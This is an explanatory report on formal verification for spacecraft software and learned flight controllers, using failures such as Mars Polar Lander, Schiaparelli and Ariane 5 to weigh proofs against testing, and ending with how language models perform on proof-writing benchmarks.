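*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) assumes a probability for each input and covers the inputs with calculated regions instead of samples. If the calculation shows that safe regions contain 99% of the probability and unsafe ones 0.2%, the chance of a safe output must lie between 99% and 99.8%. One of its test cases is a nine-input network that lands a simulated rocket stage. The bounds are certain if the assumed probabilities are right, but a new lander has little flight data for estimating those probabilities.

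Some published work uses "verification" to mean something weaker than proof. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scores recorded runs of a robot or a simulated vehicle against precise rules about its behaviour over time. This is a good way to find weaknesses for retraining, and the paper does not claim to cover untested situations. In this report's terms, it is scenario-based testing with automatic scoring. Even if all 100 runs in one of its experiments had passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been 3%.

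### Whether the network or the loop is the obstacle

Flight networks are often small, and their weights usually stay fixed after training, so the main obstacle to a proof could be the spacecraft's motion rather than the network. The clearest evidence is the quadrotor test, in which one tool proved the network safe in 13 seconds and another produced no result for the same network after three hours, because the tools connected the network to the motion differently. The docking network also supports this, since its two large layers are well within the range that Hobbs and colleagues give as typical.

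The table compares some of these problems with the flight that Hobbs and colleagues report:

| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in a plane | 4 | 4, 256, 256 and 4 units | 2 minutes |
| Attitude control | 6 | 64, 64 and 64 units | 3 seconds |
| Rover and one obstacle | 3 | 128 and 128 units | 2.5 seconds |
| Sun avoidance in orbit | about 10 | typically 2 to 6 layers of 32 to 512 units | over 20 minutes |

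The last row describes a flight test, not a proof. The figure of 10 is an estimate that includes the satellite's orientation and turning rates and the directions of the Sun and the target. It leaves out the reaction wheels and the ordinary control software.

The attitude problem comes from *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), which shows that researchers still consider it a worthwhile test. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a similar six-variable problem with networks of half, equal and double the usual size. These choices don't prove that the tools would fail on a larger problem, but three seconds is far short of 20 minutes.

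The network still causes part of the difficulty. Finding the lunar rover network's possible commands took about 90 times as long as the rest of the analysis. The network also had a larger unsafe region than the planner it imitated, partly because it copied the planner imperfectly and partly because the verifier's bounds were loose. When the controller uses a camera, the network's inputs become the main problem.

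The limit on the number of variables has also loosened. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) report calculations with up to 72 dimensions on robotics problems, fast enough for a robot to use while planning its movements. They simplified the sets so that a graphics processor can handle many at once, and trained the networks to keep the sets small. However, a planner that recalculates every few moments needs to look only a short way ahead, and they note that errors can still build up over long periods.

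Engineers may still be unable to prove an arbitrary finished network safe for a realistic spacecraft, but they may be able to do so for a network trained with that proof in mind. They can also give the network less to do. In a docking example from *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a conventional control law steers the craft and the network only adds a correction.

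Verification could be divided differently for the satellite with the Sun rule, because its network chose directions and ordinary software carried out the turns. A verifier could try to prove that the direct turn to any direction the network chooses stays at least 55 degrees from the Sun. Engineers would separately have to show that the control software never strays more than 10 degrees from that turn, after allowing for the Sun's movement. The first part involves only the network, which is the kind of problem current tools handle best. The second is a conventional control problem that depends on how well engineers know the satellite's motion after a large turn, where the simulations of the flight were least accurate.

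## Do the specification and the model match the mission, and at what cost?

Even if engineers completed both parts of that proof, it would hold only for the rule they wrote and the satellite model they used. Several well-known spacecraft losses came from a missing requirement or a wrong assumption about the vehicle. Supporters of formal methods reply that writing requirements in logic exposes many such gaps while they are still cheap to fix.

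### Chien's four problems

Chien thinks formal methods may be the best chance for reliable autonomy, because tests and human reviews can't keep up as software gets more complex. But he lists four problems that limit the use of formal methods on spacecraft.

The specification problem is that engineers have to formally describe the object they are checking, how it works, and the conditions it must meet. For a planner, these might be its model of the spacecraft, its search algorithm, and a definition of a valid plan. The planner needs the spacecraft model anyway, but the team writes the formal descriptions of the algorithm and of a valid plan mainly for the proof. Writing them takes a lot of effort, and both can contain mistakes. If the definition of a valid plan leaves out the time a camera needs to warm up, the team could prove every plan valid and the spacecraft could still take pictures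 with a cold camera. The definition therefore needs its own verification and validation.

Spacecraft are hard to represent in a formal model because the model has to include so many different kinds of things. Pointing directions are geometric, a camera is on or off, battery charge varies continuously, and some events take milliseconds while others take days. Any one of these is difficult for formal tools, and many missions involve all of them.

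Simplifying the model can introduce errors. Suppose a model records battery charge in steps of 10%, and each photograph uses 4%. If engineers round to the nearest step, photographs use no charge in the model, and a checker could approve a plan for 30 of them, which would need 120% of the battery. If they round up, each photograph counts as 10%, and the checker will reject any plan with more than ten, although a full battery could power 25. Rounding up is safe, but it rules out workable plans. Smaller steps rule out fewer of them but add states to search. According to Chien, it helps that practical problems usually have a limited size, because the tools then don't need the most general forms of logic.

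A proof often requires a complete search, which can be intractable. If 20 activities could happen in any order, there would be about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 77,000 years. A thousand computers would need 77 years, but adding three more activities would multiply the work by over 10,000. Real plans rule out many orders, and symbolic methods don't have to list them one by one, but Chien still considers a complete search impossible for many space problems. Engineers can instead search some of the possibilities for violations. This can find faults faster than ordinary tests, but like a test, it can't show that no faults remain.

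Few people have the expertise to do formal verification well. World-class specialists in formal methods checked the Curiosity rover's software for faults in concurrent tasks. They had to know which parts of the software mattered and how to describe them in a form that the tool could search. Pecheur saw the same difficulty with the Remote Agent's executive. He thought its designers would have found it much easier to model than the outside experts did, but would have had trouble learning SPIN and making the model small enough to check.

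When model checking finds no faults, even experts can't rule out that the model left one out. Pecheur therefore regards the method as better at proving designs wrong than right, and recommends using it together with testing. Model checking can find faults in concurrent tasks early, so engineers can focus their tests of the finished system on other problems, such as incompatible interfaces.

### A touchdown that happened too early

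Most of the anomalies on the Autonomous Sciencecraft were systems engineering problems, which suggests that the specification problem matters a great deal in practice. The loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 also suggests this. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor so that the software could stop the engines at touchdown. SpaceNews' *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE* reports that investigators found compelling evidence of an early engine shutdown, but had no flight data to confirm it.

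The legs unfolded about 1.5 kilometres above the ground, according to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, and the jolt could make a sensor give a false touchdown signal. If the signal lasted for two consecutive readings, the software recorded a touchdown and kept the record. The software began to use the touchdown data at a height of 40 metres (30 according to Lowry), so a false record would have made it stop the engines immediately. Dr. Dobb's gives the impact speed as 22 m/s, or about 80 km/h.

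Lowry says the designers didn't realise that the legs would bounce, but NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) and Dr. Dobb's both describe the false signals as known behaviour. The project required the software to ignore them, but according to Dr. Dobb's, the requirement didn't describe them specifically and the programmers didn't properly allow for them.

Whether a proof would have exposed the fault depends on the rule and on what the engineers assumed about the sensors:

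| Rule | Assumption about the sensors | Result for the faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| The engines stop only after the software records a touchdown | any | the rule holds |
| The engines stop only on the ground | they give a signal only on the ground | the rule holds |
| The engines stop only on the ground | they can also give a false signal while the legs unfold | the rule fails |

A proof of either of the first two rows would have been correct but useless. Engineers would have had to include the false signals in the model to get the result in the third row, and anyone who had thought about those signals that carefully might have found the fault by reading the code.

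The engineers could also have made the broader assumption that a sensor can give a false signal at any time. The checker would then have found the shutdown at 40 metres even if no one had thought about the legs. But it would also have rejected the corrected software, because a false signal could arrive at 20 metres too. The engineers would have had to work out when they could trust the sensors, and might have concluded that the software should clear its record at 40 metres and wait for new readings.

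Even that solution depends on an assumption about the hardware. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* found that the sensor had no electrical filtering, so a brief electrical disturbance could also have looked like a touchdown. A model that included only the jolt from the legs would have left out this second source of false signals.

A realistic test would probably have caught the fault. SpaceRef reports that prelaunch tests missed it because of incorrect sensor wiring, and that tests in early 2000 reproduced the false signals. The team corrected the wiring before launch but, according to NASA, never repeated the full leg deployment test. Repeating it would have cost much less than a formal proof of the landing software.

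But the case also gives some support to formal methods. After NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, over 50 senior JPL experts reviewed what could go wrong with the coming landing. They identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but they accepted the contractor's description of the software and its tests. A formal check that the software handled such a signal safely would have involved only a small part of the code, and the check would have failed.

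### An altitude below the ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli test lander on 19 October 2016, but recovered enough data to reconstruct the descent. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres. The sensor that measures rotation then stayed at its maximum reading, a condition called saturation, for about a second.

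West East Space gives a detailed timeline and the inquiry's main findings. During the saturation, the lander was swinging back and forth, but the software calculated as if it were rotating steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. This produced an error of about 165 degrees, so the lander appeared to be almost upside down. The software then used that angle to convert the radar's distance measurements into an altitude:

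altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from vertical)

For an upright lander 4 kilometres above the ground, the correct angle of 0 degrees gives a calculated altitude of 4 kilometres. With an incorrect angle of 165 degrees, the same measurement gives −3.9 kilometres, which is below ground.

Schiaparelli's software released the parachute because the calculated altitude was below the release limit. It then fired the thrusters for only 3 seconds; ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

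A proof against the written requirements would not have prevented the Schiaparelli crash. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* reports that the software had no firm requirement for handling saturation because the team's parachute model predicted that it wouldn't happen. A proof that used the same model would have excluded the situation that destroyed the lander.

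The team had also believed that the saturation signal would last 15 milliseconds, and nobody recorded its actual duration when accepting the sensor. If the angle error had grown at the same rate for only 15 milliseconds, it would have been about 2.5 degrees. The landing might therefore have passed verification even if the model had included saturation, as long as it used the 15-millisecond figure.

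A better requirement could have exposed the fault without anyone predicting the saturation:

□ (parachute releases → 0 < calculated altitude < limit)

The real software compared the altitude only with the upper limit, and −3.9 kilometres passes that test. A checker that allowed any rotation reading would have found the missing lower limit. BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports that investigators thought the lander could still have landed safely with other checks. Rejecting a negative altitude would not have been enough, though, because the lander would still have needed a correct altitude.

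Schiaparelli had one relevant runtime check, which compared the radar with the motion sensor. After their readings conflicted for more than five seconds, the software used the radar anyway, because the lander couldn't land without it, and kept the wrong angle. The check worked as its designers intended, but they hadn't planned for an error in the angle.

Testing could have found the fault only with the right input. ESA reproduced the failure in a simulation by giving the control software the erroneous data. The preflight simulations had used a parachute model that was too gentle and, according to Spaceflight101, had included no worst-case scenarios. Another thousand runs would probably have achieved little. A single test with a long sensor saturation, or a measurement of how long the real sensor stayed saturated, would have been more useful.

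### Faults that suit formal methods better

In some other failures, the right rule was already in the requirements or would apply to any program. Lowry describes the Mars Climate Orbiter as one of these. One program calculated thruster data in English units, and another read the numbers as metric, the units the requirements document specified. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the numbers were off by that factor. Checking the first program's output against the requirement would have caught the error, with or without a formal proof.

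The first Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4 that stored a value related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much greater horizontal speed, so the value exceeded this limit about 40 seconds after the start of the launch sequence. The main and backup computers both failed, and the rocket destroyed itself.

In every program, a number must fit in the space provided for it, so engineers could have tried to prove that the software met this requirement without a detailed specification of the mission. They would still have needed to know how fast the rocket could fly. A proof that used Ariane 4's trajectory would have succeeded, and anyone who reused it along with the software would have missed the fault. A test with Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the fault, but Lowry reports that nobody tested the full control system adequately.

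On Mars Pathfinder in 1997, an important task sometimes had to wait for a less important one while a third task kept the processor busy. If the wait was too long, a safety timer restarted the computer, and the mission lost science data. Engineers later judged that testers who could see only the software's inputs and outputs could not have found this fault. A model checker could search for it by trying different orders of the three tasks, provided the model included their priorities and the timer.

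These cases don't show how common each kind of fault is, because investigators write long reports about lost spacecraft and much shorter ones about faults caught in time. But the cases suggest that formal methods are most useful when the rule concerns the software itself. When the rule depends on how a parachute or a landing leg behaves, engineers also need good measurements.

### Writing requirements in logic

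Emil Vassev, who has worked on autonomous systems with NASA and ESA, accepts that people can make mistakes when they turn their intentions into formal requirements. But in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, he tells Muehlhauser that formal methods improve the requirements, which engineers can then use to generate test cases. He sees formal methods as an addition to testing. He guesses that they could help reach "up to 99%" safety, but he calls this an intuition and offers no measurements.

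NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, known as FRET, makes this easier for people who don't write logic. Engineers fill in a structured English sentence with places for the phase of the mission, the condition, the component, the timing and the response. FRET then translates the sentence into logic. A requirement for Mars Polar Lander might have looked like this:

*In descent, when the altitude falls below 40 metres, the landing software shall immediately clear the touchdown record.*

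The structure makes vague requirements easier to spot. For example, "Ignore false signals" doesn't specify when a signal counts as false or what the software should do with a record it has already made.

Logic also makes contradictions easier to find. Suppose a spacecraft has these two requirements:

- When the Sun comes within 50 degrees of the instrument, the spacecraft shall begin to turn away within 10 seconds.
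- While the camera is taking a picture, the spacecraft shall not turn.

If a picture takes 30 seconds and the Sun comes within 50 degrees after 5 seconds, the first requirement requires a turn by second 15 and the second forbids one until second 30, so no software can satisfy both. A reviewer might miss this conflict if the requirements were a hundred pages apart, but an automatic checker can produce the example. The checker can't decide whether the picture is worth the risk to the instrument.

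seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the core program that shares a computer's processor and memory among other programs. Its developers reported in 2009 that the first stage of a proof had led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed version. About half of those changes concerned bugs in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

Tests can then check the assumptions that remain. If a proof for Schiaparelli had included the explicit assumption that saturation lasts at most 15 milliseconds, engineers would have known to measure the saturation time on the real sensor. If it was longer, they could have corrected the model and rerun the proof. NASA similarly recommends repeating tests after any change to the hardware or software, unless there is a clear reason not to.

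This works only for assumptions that someone has written down. It is also harder with learned controllers, since nobody can specify, for example, every image of a docking port. Lin and Logsdon, in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a student poster from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, consider complete specifications impractical for learned behaviour. They add that evidence about a model doesn't automatically apply to the whole autonomous system.

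### What a proof costs

The seL4 project also gives one of the clearest figures for the effort a full proof takes. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Proving that the code matched its specification took about 20 person-years, 9 for general tools and methods and 11 for seL4 itself. The developers estimated that they could verify a similar kernel in about 6 person-years.

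Perseverance's onboard planner has about 56,000 lines of code. A proof would take about 71 person-years at seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, or about 39 at the lower estimate. This comparison is crude, because a planner is a different kind of program and the work may grow faster than the number of lines. But it helps explain why a mission wouldn't try to prove all of its software correct.

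Model checking can take far less effort than a proof like seL4's. Modelling the Remote Agent's executive took 12 person-weeks for about 3,000 lines of code, less than a tenth of seL4's effort per line. However, that work checked only two properties of a simplified model, whereas the seL4 proof covered the behaviour of the actual code.

Software growth adds to the cost. Lowry gives about 3,000 lines of flight code for Voyager, launched in 1977, and 160,000 for Mars Pathfinder, launched in 1996. In his model, the number of critical errors is proportional to software size raised to the power of 1.2, so doubling the size produces about 2.3 times as many errors. This figure is a rough guide, because he had few counts of actual errors and based the model on cost and schedule data instead.

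Money for a proof may also come out of the testing budget. Mars Polar Lander had about half of Mars Pathfinder's budget, and many of its developers worked 60 hours a week. With so little time and money, the project would have done better to repeat the leg deployment test than to attempt a large proof. A small proof about the touchdown code might also have been worthwhile, especially if the project's own programmers could have done it.

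### What language models can take over

Language models could make proofs much cheaper, because a proof checker can verify each step they write. If a step is invalid, the checker rejects it and the language model can try again. Engineers still have to trust the checker, but not the language model.

Bursuc and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a collection of 12,504 formal specifications in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually needs more detailed proofs. On the narrower task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

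Those models received the specification as part of the task. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) also tested whether models could write one from an English description, using 189 small programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the original tests, wrote a correct and complete specification 51% of the time. It found a proof in only 3.6% of cases, with one attempt per task. Newer models probably do considerably better at both, but spacecraft software is much larger and harder to describe than these tasks.

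The researchers could score the specifications because they already had correct ones for comparison, which a spacecraft team does not. If engineers asked a language model to prove that Mars Polar Lander's engines stop only after the software records a touchdown, it might write a flawless proof in minutes, but the lander would still crash even though the checker accepted the proof.

A language model could help here too, by listing ways a leg sensor might give a false signal or by translating a formal rule back into English for the engineers who designed the legs. But it can't determine from the requirements how long the false signal lasts. Someone has to measure that by unfolding the real legs with the sensors connected correctly.
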